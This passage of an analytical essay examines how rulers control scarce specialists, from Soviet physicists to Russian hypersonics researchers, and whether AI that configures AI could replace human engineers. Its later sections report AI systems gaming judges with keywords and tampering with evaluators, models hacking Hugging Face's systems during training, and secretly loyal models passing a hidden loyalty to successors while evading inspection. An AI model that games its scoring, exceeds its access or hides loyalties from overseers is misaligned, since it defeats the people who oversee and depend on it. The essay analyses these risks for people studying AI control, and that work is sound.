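Kapitsa spent the next years doing small experiments at his country house. He got his institute back in 1955, after Beria's fall, but still couldn't travel abroad. In memoirs excerpted in Time's *Troubles with Intellectuals*, Khrushchev regretted refusing to let him go and blamed him for turning down military work. That accusation is at best incomplete, since Kapitsa had sat on the bomb committee and supplied oxygen for making explosives.

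### What the bomb physicists won

Soviet physicists who stayed on the bomb project lived well. *Handwritten notes by Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program* (1946) records a meeting with Stalin, Beria and Molotov on 25 January 1946. Stalin said the state could let several thousand people live well, and several thousand "better than very well", with country houses and cars. The notes are better evidence than a memoir because Kurchatov wrote them at the time, though he may have expected the police to read them.

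At the meeting where the leaders offered physicists luxury, somebody expressed misgivings about whether Kapitsa and three other leading physicists were working for the good of the country. Many of the weapons scientists lived in a closed town that didn't appear on maps, where they had good food and housing but couldn't come and go freely.

Beria couldn't check the physics himself, but he had other ways to judge the work. He could compare what his scientists told him with secret information about the American bomb. The project's leaders also gave similar tasks to two separate groups to see whether their results differed. Kozhevnikov suggests that Beria may have done this to keep the scientists dependent on him. The duplication required extra people and materials, which Kapitsa considered a waste. Finally, the test in August 1949 would show whether the bomb worked.

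The physicists may also have protected their subject. In August 1948 a public campaign against genetics destroyed many biologists' careers. Physicists were preparing for a similar meeting in March 1949, where critics hoped to condemn leading colleagues, relativity and quantum mechanics. The meeting never took place, and Kozhevnikov thinks Kurchatov probably intervened. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (1999) also links the physicists' resistance to the weapons programme.

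This explanation is plausible, since nobody could build the bomb without the theories under attack. But a review in International Socialism of a book by the historian Ethan Pollock argues that the reason was obvious while conceding that the records he studied don't state it. In a popular story, Stalin tells Beria to leave the physicists in peace because they can always shoot them later, but this is only an anecdote from later recollections.

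Scarcity protects experts only if the ruler knows he needs them. Biologists were also scarce, and Soviet farming needed them, but they lost because Stalin believed their opponents, who promised him better harvests. Bad advice about crops takes years to show and is easy to blame on the weather, whereas a failed bomb test would have embarrassed him at once.

The Soviet physicists had won little political freedom, as Andrei Sakharov, a leading designer of the country's hydrogen bomb, discovered. The state gave him its highest civilian honour three times, but in 1968 it took away his access to secret work after his essay calling for intellectual freedom appeared in the West. In 1980, by which time other people could design the bombs, it banished him to the city of Gorky. His fellow physicist Kapitsa asked the head of the KGB to let Sakharov continue his scientific work.

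### Red and expert

In the late 1950s Mao Zedong demanded that China's specialists be both "red and expert", or politically committed as well as able. The slogan implied that China could avoid a tradeoff between loyalty and competence. In practice, political meetings took engineers away from their work, and the party could check their attendance more easily than the accuracy of their calculations.

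American distrust of Qian Xuesen, a leading rocket scientist in California, greatly helped China's missile programme. Qian lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of communism. The US government then stopped him from leaving the country for five years, but got little from keeping him because it wouldn't let him work on secret projects. In 1955 it let him go to China, where he helped to found the missile programme.

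During the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966, Mao encouraged attacks on experts and officials. The prime minister, Zhou Enlai, tried to shield the weapons programmes. China still tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967 and launched a satellite in April 1970.

But the protection was uneven. In June 1968, members of a rival faction beat Yao Tongbin, a missile materials specialist, to death. Zhou then ordered special protection for key scientists, but Zhao Jiuzhang, who had helped start the satellite programme, killed himself that October. Investigators persecuted staff at the nuclear weapons base in Qinghai well after the order.

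Yao's killers also belonged to the missile ministry. Colleagues or local officials can endanger even a specialist whom the country's leaders want to protect, because they may gain more from destroying him than they lose if a missile is late.

### China's travel limits on AI staff

Chinese authorities now subject people who build AI to some of the restrictions they have long imposed on nuclear scientists. In 2025 they advised leading AI founders and researchers to avoid the United States, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. By May 2026 some staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed approval for any foreign trip. Officials reportedly chose them for their importance to the country, regardless of rank.

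In September, Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. The article relies on unnamed sources, who didn't know whether the rule covered the families of everyone under restriction. Nobody has reported a threat to harm these relatives, so the rule is much milder than Trotsky's register, but a researcher whose children are in China still has a strong reason to return.

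Formal rules that took effect the same month allow exit bans on people who endanger "industrial or technological security", AFP reported in *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). An analyst told AFP that officials could define such offences vaguely and adjust them easily.

The restrictions might lose China some of the people it wants to keep. Suppose 100 Chinese researchers work abroad, and 40 would come home if they could leave again but only 15 if they couldn't. A ban that kept 10 researchers from emigrating would also keep 25 from returning. These numbers are invented, and no public study has measured the real effect. In Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war*, Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, said that returns to China might now be "one way journeys". He was also not surprised by the restrictions, given what American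 companies pay.

Most of these people build models rather than configure them for ministries, so a Chinese ministry depends on them much as an American agency depends on OpenAI's staff.

### Treason trials and tax breaks in Russia

Russia has prosecuted some of its scarcest specialists. On 5 May 2026 a court in Novosibirsk sentenced Valery Zvegintsev, 82, and Vladislav Galkin, 71, to 12 and a half years each for treason. Reuters' *Two more Russian hypersonic scientists are convicted of treason* reports at least ten such cases in a decade against researchers in hypersonics, the study of flight at more than five times the speed of sound. Russia uses hypersonic missiles in its war against Ukraine, and Vladimir Putin boasts about them.

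The court heard the case in secret, so outsiders can't judge the evidence. The state news agency TASS traced the case to an article on gas dynamics in an Iranian journal, according to The Moscow Times' *Novosibirsk Court Jails 2 Hypersonic Researchers for Treason* (2026). Both men pleaded not guilty, and supporters of the accused scientists say the security services had approved their publications and travel in advance. An appeal began on 29 October 2026, but the judges adjourned it for a medical examination of Galkin, according to Kommersant's *Медэкспертиза назначена осужденному за госизмену сибирскому физику* (2026).

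If the supporters are right, obeying the rules didn't protect scientists, so the trials gave them little reason to be more loyal and some reason to protect themselves by publishing less or leaving the field. In a 2023 open letter, colleagues at Zvegintsev's institute warned of an "impending collapse" of Russian aerodynamics and said they couldn't see how to continue if any article might lead to a treason charge, according to The Insider's *Two Russian physicists working in hypersonic research jailed for 12.5 years*. Reuters adds that they thought the cases were deterring young people. The colleagues were defending their friends, so they had a reason to stress the damage.

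The prosecutions also turned specialists against one another. The Insider's *“Hypersonics case” becomes Russia's largest treason case against scientists* describes how Alexander Kuranov, the head of a hypersonics company, cooperated with investigators and testified against at least two colleagues. He received seven years, although the minimum for treason is 12. Another defendant, Valery Golubkin, wrote that his supervisor's testimony had led to his arrest. Specialists can't bargain as a group if each may shorten his sentence by accusing the others.

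Russia treated its computer programmers much more gently. Many left after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. That December the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said about 100,000 were still abroad, or roughly a tenth of the staff of Russian technology companies.

The government offered those who stayed military deferments and cheap mortgages, and it suspended profit tax for their employers. When it began to call up reservists that September, it exempted many technology workers with degrees, and it didn't close the border to them.

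The difference probably has more to do with how easily each group could leave and be watched than with scarcity, since experts on hypersonic flight are much scarcer than programmers. A programmer could go to Armenia and quickly find a new employer, while an 82-year-old with secret knowledge of missiles had nowhere to go. There were also too many programmers to watch individually. An engineer who configures a ministry's AI has the programmer's portable skills but may know as many secrets as the missile expert.

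### What each method costs

The methods in these cases prevent different kinds of disloyalty, and each makes the specialists less useful in some way:

| Method | What it deters or prevents | Cost in performance | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political overseer | Treason that a layman can recognise | Slower decisions and divided command | When the overseer can't understand the work |
| Hostages | Desertion | Fear of any failure that might look like treason | When the betrayal removes the ruler |
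| Privilege | Leaving for a better life elsewhere | Money, and resentment among those who go without | When the specialist wants something other than comfort |
| Isolation, including prison and exit bans | Escape and leaks | Lost contact with foreign research, and fewer people willing to enter the field | When the specialist can do harm from inside |
| Training loyal successors | Dependence on the old specialists | Years of teaching and beginners' mistakes | When the successors acquire ambitions of their own |

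Rulers usually combined several methods, so it's difficult to tell which one worked. They gave the bomb physicists privileges but kept them isolated, and they controlled the tsarist officers with commissars, rations and hostages. It's also difficult to know how much better the specialists would have done if free, except in cases like Kapitsa's, where the state kept a great experimenter from his experiments for two years.

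Imprisoning a specialist probably harms the ruler least when the specialist already knows how to do the work and other people can test it, as with Tupolev's bomber. It does more harm when the ruler needs the specialist to report problems. An engineer may keep quiet about a fault in a benefit system if the last person to report one went to jail for causing it.

### Whether specialists gain power

Historians of Soviet science often find that specialists won resources, and sometimes safety, but seldom power. The evidence is strongest for resources. Kapitsa got an institute, and the bomb physicists got country houses. Safety was far less reliable. Palchinsky, Tsirulnikov, Yao and Zvegintsev had rare skills the state wanted, but each was still killed, imprisoned or sentenced to prison by the state or its supporters.

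Power is harder to assess because it depends on what counts as power. Kapitsa ran his own government department for three years. Song Jian, a Chinese missile scientist whom Zhou had protected, went further. The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Just One Child* (2008) that his mathematical forecasts of population helped persuade China's leaders to adopt the one-child policy around 1980. His influence gave him no power to block orders, but it affected hundreds of millions of people, and few officials could check his calculations.

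People with engineering degrees eventually ruled both countries. Leonid Brezhnev, who trained as a metallurgist in the 1930s, replaced Khrushchev in 1964, and all nine members of China's top leadership body in 2002 had trained as engineers. However, they rose through their parties by making political alliances, not because they had technical skills that no one else could supply.

Military officers are an exception to any rule that specialists don't take power. In many countries, generals have used their troops to overthrow the government. Control over something that can hurt the ruler seems to matter more than having a rare skill. A physicist who designs a bomb doesn't control it, while a colonel with ordinary skills may control a tank regiment near the palace.

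### How configuration staff differ

Bomb designers couldn't change a warhead from their desks once the army had it. An engineer with the right credential can change a benefit system any day, so the minister can't be sure from a successful test in March what the system will do in April.

A government's AI also acts on the government itself. It might read personnel files, pay the police and draft the ruler's orders, whereas Soviet missiles were pointed at other countries. The closest Soviet parallel may be the secret police, who held files even on the leaders. Stalin removed two successive heads of the secret police, Genrikh Yagoda and Nikolai Yezhov, and had them shot. Within four months of Stalin's death, the other leaders arrested Beria with the army's help. They feared him because he controlled the police and their files, not because he had expertise that was hard to replace.

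Coercing configuration staff is riskier than coercing aircraft designers, because an engineer who can install a new system prompt can change how the AI behaves from the next conversation. When an imprisoned designer drew a faulty wing, other people still had to build and fly it. A ruler could reduce the risk by having someone he trusts test and install the changes.

An exit ban could make matters worse, because an unhappy engineer who is forced to stay and keep working still needs credentials to do his job, and he now has a grievance as well. If the government lets him emigrate, it can cancel his credentials on his last day, although he may take his knowledge of the system's weaknesses with him.

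## Whether AI that writes the configuration removes the human layer

A ruler who can't trust his engineers or safely force them to stay may hope to replace them with machines. The US National Security Agency (NSA) announced a similar plan in 2013, after Edward Snowden leaked its secrets to the press.

### The NSA's plan for fewer administrators

Snowden, a contractor, was one of about 1,000 system administrators who helped run the NSA's networks. Two months after the first leaks, the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told a conference in New York that he was cutting their number by about 90 percent. He said the agency had been using people to move data and secure networks, although machines were "probably better" at such work. Equipo Nizkor's *NSA to cut system administrators by 90 percent to limit data access* (2013), a copy of a Reuters report, adds that the NSA said it had begun these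 efforts before the leaks and then sped them up.

Schneier (2013), in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins*, doubted that any administrator believed it was possible to automate 90 percent of his job. He argued that computer systems need trusted people to run them, and that an agency with as much computing power as the NSA would need thousands of them, some of whom would be whistleblowers.

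Three years later, auditors checked seven of the 40 security measures the NSA had adopted after the leaks. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) credits the agency with sorting its administrators into tiers and taking special access away from people who didn't need it. But it had not reduced its number of "privileged users", who have more access than ordinary work requires. In the summer of 2013, the agency removed many users' access and made them apply by email to get it back. It reported this as a reduction, but the number rose steadily as people re-enrolled.

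FCW's *Watchdog* (2017) nevertheless says the audit shows that the NSA cut the number of its system administrators. Both accounts could be right if administrators were only some of the privileged users. The released audit has its figures blacked out, so it doesn't show how close the NSA came to 90 percent. The NSA itself may not have known how many privileged users it started with, because it no longer had the spreadsheet that listed them.

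In its reply to the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, the NSA stressed that its needs changed daily and that its systems and the people who ran them had to change too. This may be why the number kept rising. Software in 2013 could take over tasks that an administrator did the same way every time, but people still had to do the rest. AI can do some of that remaining work, so the NSA's experience is only weak evidence about what a ruler could automate now.

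### Four stages of automation

AI could gradually take over configuring other AI systems. The table shows what people would still do at each stage, with a rough guess at how many of them a single benefit system would need.

| What the AI does | What people still do | People needed |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts a prompt, which a person approves | State the goal, read every draft and install it | At least one, and more as the number of changes grows |
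| Tests and revises the prompt against a goal | Choose the test cases and the score, and accept the final version | Two or three, including someone who knows the policy |
| Approves changes | Set the rules for approval and handle the cases the AI refers to them | One or two |
| Trains its successor | State the goal and decide whether to switch to the successor | Possibly the ruler alone |

At every stage, somebody also has to hold the *root credentials*, which override all the others. Their holder can replace the AI, lock everyone else out or switch the system off. Even if people do little of the AI work, a large data centre still needs technicians, electricians and guards, probably dozens of them. Some of these workers could cut off the power, though few could rewrite a prompt.

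Using AI to draft changes can increase the number of people a ministry needs. Suppose its engineers write 40 changes a week and each change takes an hour to review, which is a full-time job for one reviewer. If AI helps the engineers write eight times as many, the ministry needs eight reviewers, or its one reviewer has to check each change less carefully.

The reviewers don't need to be as skilled, though. A loyal official who couldn't write a long prompt may still be able to read one and notice that it favours a certain company. At this stage, AI weakens the fourth premise, that the configuration staff need rare skill, but doesn't reduce the number of staff. The ruler can then choose them for loyalty while sacrificing less ability.

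### How an AI improves a prompt

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a method that rewrites prompts by trial and error. People supply a simple starting prompt, a set of example tasks, a way to score the answers and a limit on the number of runs. In a housing office, the examples might be 300 past applications with the correct decisions. The method then works like this:

1. The program sets some of the examples aside for comparing prompts and scores the starting prompt on them.
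2. It picks a prompt from its pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt, and runs it on a few of the other examples.
3. A language model reads the prompt, the record of those runs, the scores and any written comments, such as "misread a Polish bank statement". It works out what went wrong and rewrites the prompt.
4. The program tries the new prompt on the same few examples. If the average score rises, the new prompt joins the pool, and the program scores it on the examples it set aside.
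5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until it runs out of runs, then returns the prompt with the best average on the examples it set aside.

In step 2, the program may pick a prompt that does best on particular examples instead of the one with the best average. So a prompt that handles foreign bank statements unusually well can be kept despite a mediocre average, and a later version may build on it. On four sets of tasks, this raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 points when the program always tried to improve the prompt with the best average.

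Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on six sets of tasks. The average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from 53 to 65, and its score on questions that require facts from several documents rose from 38 to 69. The program expanded one of the starting prompts for those questions from a single sentence to about a page of advice. For example, the new prompt includes an instruction to search for the whole region when the question concerns the region but a document gives the population of a parish.

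With another small model, the method beat a common kind of fine-tuning by about six points on average and used about a sixth as many runs, although fine-tuning did better on competition mathematics. Prompts the program wrote for that model also raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by nine points. An agency that switches suppliers might therefore keep much of the benefit of its improved prompts.

A program can write the final prompt, but a person still has to choose the examples and the score, which gives that person a lot of power over the result. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing the score, so that the program searched for text that made a model worse at mathematics. The text was not allowed to contradict the task or omit anything the model needed. The resulting prompt included remarks about honey, the length of the Nile and the way dolphins sleep. GPT-5 Mini's success rate fell from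 76 to 10 percent, mostly because the model gave a blank placeholder instead of an answer.

A minister who read that prompt might wonder why it mentioned dolphins, but she would have no reason to expect so much damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) makes the general point that people can inspect a prompt and still struggle to predict what a small change to it will do.

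The score can also cause harm that nobody intends. Suppose a housing office scores prompts by the share of applicants who don't appeal. Out of 1,000 applications, the old prompt wrongly refuses 100, and 60 of those applicants appeal, so it scores 94 percent. The program then finds a prompt that refuses the same 100 people in letters so vague that only 20 appeal. The score rises to 98 percent even though the office treats no applicant better.

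Automatic methods for revising prompts often exploit the score. *PrefPO* (2026) used an AI judge to look for prompts that gamed the scoring criteria. The judge flagged 86 percent of the prompts from an earlier method, TextGrad, and 37 percent of those from the paper's own method. It also flagged 12.8 percent of the original prompts, which no program had revised, so some of the flags were probably wrong.

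A ruler who uses such a method needs fewer skilled prompt writers, but he still needs at least one person who can recognize a good decision and tell when the score has stopped measuring it. In a benefit office, that person is more likely to be an experienced caseworker than an engineer, and the office may have dismissed its caseworkers when it automated their jobs.

### When AI approves the changes

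Some systems now change much more than their prompts. A *harness* is the software around a model, including its prompts, tools, memory and permissions, so it covers most of what "configuration" means here. *Self-Harness* (2026) tests whether a model can propose limited changes to its own harness. In *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rewrites all the code that runs it, including the system prompt, except for a separate program that it can't change. That program calls the model, carries out its commands and records what it does, so the people who control the program can still see what the agent has done and stop it.

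A person or a second AI then has to decide which changes to keep. If an AI does this, the agent may learn to raise its scores without improving its work. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that detected that an AI judge gave higher marks to explanations containing certain keywords. The program changed the prompt so that every explanation began with a standard passage full of those keywords, which raised the marks but did not improve the explanations. The judge was also less reliable than it had seemed. It agreed with people's verdicts 80 percent of the time on the small set its developers had used to adjust it, but only 52 percent of the time on the full set.

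An agent with enough access could also interfere with the judge directly. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) lists tampering with the evaluator among the recurring failures of such systems. In its tests, changing one part at a time and checking each change before it took effect worked better than letting the AI rewrite everything.

Anthropic already uses AI to check AI on a large scale. In August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time. By the company's account, a monitor screened every action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or more than 20,000 that month. A separate system reviewed the agents' work afterward and flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious reached a person, according to Mint's *AI's role in building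 AI surging?*.

One or two people could read 50 cases a week. They would see one in 2,000 of the flagged records, and whoever configures the monitor decides which ones. A ministry with a similar arrangement would need very few reviewers, but they would rely on a ranking they couldn't check by reading the cases they received.

### How far the developers have got

Most figures on AI that builds AI come from the companies that sell it and concern their own research, not government work. They still give some idea of how much a ruler might be able to automate.

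Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase. Another copy of Claude reviews proposed changes before they take effect, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai service. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

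In one of the company's research projects, which tested whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, AI agents designed every experiment themselves. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23 percent of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one, while the agents closed 97 percent. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the agents' solution didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

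In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. On this scale, "leads" means that the AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that Claude was not fully autonomous in any part of the work the company measured. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to give several outside organisations access similar to that of its own employees, which may eventually allow outsiders to check such claims.

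OpenAI is also trying to automate its research. Ghaffary reports that in early September the company said it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a startup. People at OpenAI could still stop the training, but they did so only after the break-in.

Anthropic and OpenAI have some of the world's best AI engineers to step in when an agent gets stuck. A housing ministry with two administrators would probably have to leave more problems unsolved. But adjusting a benefit system is much easier than inventing a better AI model, so a ministry might be able to automate most of its configuration before those companies can automate their research.

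### A ruler with nobody left to bribe

If the trend continues, AI might replace the last engineers too. The ruler would state what he wanted, and the AI would write the configuration, check it, train its own successor and guard the credentials. No engineer would be left to take his enemies' bribes or refuse his orders. Forethought expects that a leader who had seized power with human help could eventually replace even his closest allies with loyal AI systems.

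In the earlier example, 20 engineers who could each change everything had a 64 percent chance of including at least one traitor. With no engineers, that particular risk is zero. The ruler also no longer has to choose between an able engineer and a loyal one.

But the ruler would have to state his goals in far more detail than rulers usually do. Lavingia's contract prompt, for example, had to specify whether a hospital could do without an outside firm to manage its equipment. If each AI system raises 200 such questions and the ruler spends ten minutes on each, one system would take him 33 hours, and 100 systems would take nearly two years of full-time work. He would have to leave most of the questions to other people or to the AI. If he leaves them to people, those people regain some of the discretion that automation was supposed to remove, even if they never touch the configuration.

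### Who configures the first configurer

An AI that configures other systems has its own configuration, which a person initially had to set up. If that person hid something in it, dismissing them later might not remove it.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, described a similar problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler is a program that translates the code people write into the code a computer runs. Since a compiler is itself a program, programmers normally use an old compiler to produce a new one. Thompson explained how someone could take advantage of this:

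1. He adds an instruction to the compiler's code. Whenever it translates the program that checks passwords, it inserts a secret password that also works.
2. He adds a second instruction. Whenever the compiler translates a new version of itself, it inserts both instructions.
3. He produces a working compiler from this code, then deletes both instructions from the code that people can read.

Anyone who now reads the source code for the password program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. Yet each new compiler still contains both instructions, because the old one put them there, so Thompson's password would keep working even if he left the organisation.

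David A. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, counters this trick by using an unrelated compiler to rebuild the suspect one from its readable code, in two steps. If the result differs from the suspect compiler, something is wrong. The method works because a clean compiler produces exactly the same output from the same input each time, which AI training normally doesn't. If a ruler has two unrelated AI systems train a model on the same data, he will get two different models even when both systems are untampered, so he can't use the difference to detect tampering.

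AI training is also less reliable for the traitor, because a hidden loyalty might weaken or change as one model trains another, while a compiler copies its hidden instructions exactly. Forethought worries about AI systems capable enough to pass a loyalty on deliberately. A company's chief executive could order his AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, until some of them ended up in the government or the army. When officials tested a model before buying it, the loyalty might already have been introduced several generations earlier.

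Forethought also points out that, as of April 2025, it would have been very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a leading model without anyone noticing, because doing so took a lot of technical labour. If AI does that labour, there may be no human witnesses. A ruler who replaces his engineers with AI therefore loses people who could warn him of a betrayal as well as people who could betray him.

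Inspectors get a new chance to find the hidden loyalty in each generation of models. Suppose they have a 20 percent chance of finding it each time, and each model passes it on intact. If the chances are independent, the loyalty has about a 33 percent chance of escaping notice for five generations. If the inspectors use the same tools every time and always miss what they missed the first time, its chance of escaping notice is 80 percent. Existing tools miss many hidden behaviours, and later models may be better at hiding them.

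Inheritance could also help the ruler. If his first AI is loyal to him, it has reason to make its successors loyal, and it may do this more carefully than a tired engineer would. His choice of the first system and the people who set it up would then matter more than any later appointment. A ruler who trusts those people might benefit from automating while they are still in charge.

### What the supplier holds

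A ruler who has dismissed his engineers depends on the AI and usually on the company that supplies it. In the standard theory of delegation, the person who delegates a task sets the terms and can take the task back. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* that governments often can't do this with AI, because outside vendors and standard products limit what they can ask for. Once AI has replaced an agency's human experts, the agency may no longer be able to do the work without it.

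They also borrow the idea of a "competence-control dilemma", in which people want capable agents but may be unable to monitor or overrule an agent that knows far more than they do. This resembles the loyalty-competence tradeoff, except that the AI doesn't need ambitions of its own to cause trouble. Its results can depart from what the government wants because of biased data or a badly chosen goal.

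In a survey experiment in Britain, Wuttke and colleagues found that descriptions of efficient AI services increased people's trust in government but reduced their sense of control. When the descriptions drew attention to dependence on the AI, or to other risks of delegation, trust and sense of control both fell sharply. The experiment measured the public's reaction and did not test whether governments actually lose control, so their argument about governments is still mostly theoretical.

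A government without its own engineers could still come to depend on its supplier. If the supplier of a benefit system tripled its price, a minister with three engineers could have them test in a few weeks whether a rival's model would do as well. A minister with no engineers would have to ask the AI, which the supplier built, or the rival, which wants the contract. She would probably take longer to switch, so the supplier could demand more from her.

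The supplier may also have automated its own work. Forethought expects that once AI can develop AI, a company's human researchers could lose access to the most powerful models, perhaps leaving only a few senior leaders with access. The ruler would then depend on a few executives he didn't hire, and couldn't arrest if they lived abroad, instead of a team of engineers he had hired and could question in person.

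The ruler could try to avoid this by running a model on machines the government owns, so that no supplier can change it or switch it off. The supplier may still have hidden something in the model before delivery. The ruler also needs people to run the machines and, unless he is content to use the same model for years, someone to provide the next one.

### Whether the AI could explain itself

Perhaps the ruler doesn't need engineers to explain his systems to him, because an able and faithful AI could do it. It could answer his questions at any hour, at a level he could follow, and as many times as he needed. He might come to understand his government better than any ruler who had to rely on busy officials.

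He can't rely on what the AI tells him until he knows it is faithful. Suppose he is 95 percent confident that it is. If he asks, a faithful AI will say yes, and so will a competent disloyal one, so the answer leaves him at 95 percent. Even if a disloyal AI revealed its disloyalty one time in ten, a reassuring answer would raise his confidence only to about 95.5 percent.

He learns more from explanations that he can compare with something else. If the AI tells him that the benefit system treats every town alike, he can ask it to predict the decisions on 1,000 old applications, then have somebody run them. But each check of this kind brings another person back:

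| What the ruler needs to know | How he could find out | Whom he has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| That the AI is describing the configuration actually in use | Compare the file it describes with the one on the machines | Whoever copies the file from the machines |
| That its explanation fits what the system does | Compare its predictions with real decisions | Whoever chooses the applications and counts the results |
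| That it would report a fault | Have someone plant a fault secretly and see whether the AI mentions it | Whoever plants the fault and can remove it |
| That he can do something about a bad answer | Practise switching to an older version or another supplier | Whoever holds the root credentials |

A disloyal AI might pass these checks if it could recognise planted faults, because it could report those and stay silent about real ones. But it would have to deceive the ruler consistently about decisions that other people could see, which is harder than reassuring him once.

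The ruler could learn to do some of this himself if he had the time. Otherwise, he needs a few honest, careful people. They wouldn't need to be brilliant engineers if an AI from another supplier did the laborious parts, so he could pick them almost entirely for loyalty. But if he gave all four jobs to the same trusted cousin, the cousin could hide a fault from him about as easily as an engineer could.

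## Whether engineers who can refuse are a danger or a safeguard

An engineer who refuses an order is a problem for the ruler, but the refusal may benefit the public, depending on what the ruler ordered and what the engineer is loyal to.

### A person, an office or the law

Suppose parliament cuts housing benefit by 10 percent. The cut is unpopular, but nobody doubts that it is valid, and the ruler tells an engineer to configure the benefit system to apply it. A month later, he tells her to configure the tax agency's AI to select 500 of his critics for audit.

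| What she is loyal to | The benefit cut | The audits | After the ruler loses an election |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ruler himself | Applies it because he wants it | Selects the critics | May obstruct his successor |
| His office | Applies it | Depends on what she thinks the office may order | Works for his successor |
| The law | Applies it because it is valid | Refuses | Works for his successor, within the same limits |

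An engineer who refuses to apply the cut is disloyal by all three standards. One who refuses to select the critics is disloyal to the ruler but loyal to the law. A ruler who vets his staff for loyalty to himself will try to keep both out.

Loyalty to an office is the hardest kind to apply, because someone has to decide where the office's powers end. If the government's chief lawyer signs an opinion that the audits are legal, an engineer loyal to the office may accept it, while one loyal to the law would still ask whether a court would agree.

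Richard Nixon's White House gave an order much like the second one in September 1972. His lawyer John Dean handed the head of the US tax agency, Johnnie Walters, a list of about 490 people connected with the campaign of Nixon's election opponent, and asked him to investigate them. Walters took the list to the treasury secretary, George Shultz. Both men owed their jobs to Nixon, but Shultz told Walters to do nothing, and Walters locked the list in his safe and later gave it to a congressional committee.

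### Why unlawful orders used to need many people

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point as Forethought about a ruler's dependence on other people, and calls reliance on an "imperfectly loyal human workforce" a significant safeguard against tyranny.

Officials may refuse to break the law for a ruler partly because they fear prison or lawsuits from their victims. An AI system has no such fear. If AI does the officials' work, the engineers who configure it may be the last people involved whom a court could punish, so their willingness to refuse matters more.

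But engineers who can refuse protect the public less well than the officials did. Suppose the ruler needs 100 human inspectors to audit his 500 critics, and each inspector has a 20 percent chance of refusing. About 20 refuse. He can give their cases to the other 80, but any of the 20 might tell a newspaper. If he needs only one engineer, who also has a 20 percent chance of refusing, he has an 80 percent chance of getting all 500 audits without an objection. If she refuses, he can ask a second engineer, and the chance that both refuse is 4 percent.

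This assumes that the ruler has a second engineer who can do the work. It also treats the engineers' decisions as independent, although the second might be braver after seeing the first refuse, or more frightened after seeing what happened to her. A ruler can watch five engineers closely and make an example of one. He may also have screened them for willingness to carry out such an order. Even a group that refuses together may not stop him, as the 21 technologists who resigned from the US DOGE Service found.

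### The politician as a dilettante

The case against relying on engineers starts with the fact that nobody elected them. In *Economy and Society*, published soon after his death in 1920, the German sociologist Max Weber argued that a political leader facing trained officials is like a dilettante facing experts, whether the officials serve a king, a parliament or the people. He added that officials increase their advantage by keeping what they know secret.

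One of Weber's examples is Frederick the Great, the 18th-century king of Prussia, who issued decrees to abolish serfdom. His officials ignored the decrees as the passing ideas of a dilettante, so the peasants remained serfs.

An engineer can ignore an order less visibly, because automation has given her much of the discretion that officials used to have. Suppose the benefit cut is meant to save 100 million a year. An engineer who dislikes it adds an instruction to spare anyone who "might suffer hardship", and the model spares 40 percent of claimants. The government saves only 60 million, and the minister may blame a bad forecast. The engineer has overruled parliament without telling anyone, even if many claimants would thank her. An engineer who thinks benefits are too generous could use the same discretion to make the cut deeper.

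In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, Weber said that an official who thinks an order is wrong should object, but that if his superior insists, he should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed. This is good advice for the benefit cut but bad advice for the audits. However, Weber also held that officials in a modern state owe obedience to legal rules, which bind their superiors too.

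An engineer who refuses openly usurps less of the government's authority than one who refuses in secret. If she tells the minister that she won't apply the cut, the minister can give the job to someone else, and a court can rule on whether the cut is valid. If she hides her refusal in the prompt, she decides the matter herself. But secrecy may be the only way to obstruct a ruler who would jail her for refusing.

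### René Carmille's punched cards

René Carmille's defenders say he secretly obstructed his government. He was a French army officer and an expert on punched cards, which store facts about a person as patterns of holes that a machine can sort. After Germany defeated France in 1940, he set up a statistics service for the Vichy government, which collaborated with the Germans. His service created the identity number that France still uses for social security. He was also secretly compiling a file of 2.5 million demobilised soldiers so that the army could call some of them up again.

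In July 1941, Carmille's service ran a census of occupations in unoccupied France, and question 11 asked whether the person was "of Jewish race". Separately, a Vichy law of June 1941 made Jews register with the authorities, and the service agreed to process about 110,000 of the registration forms.

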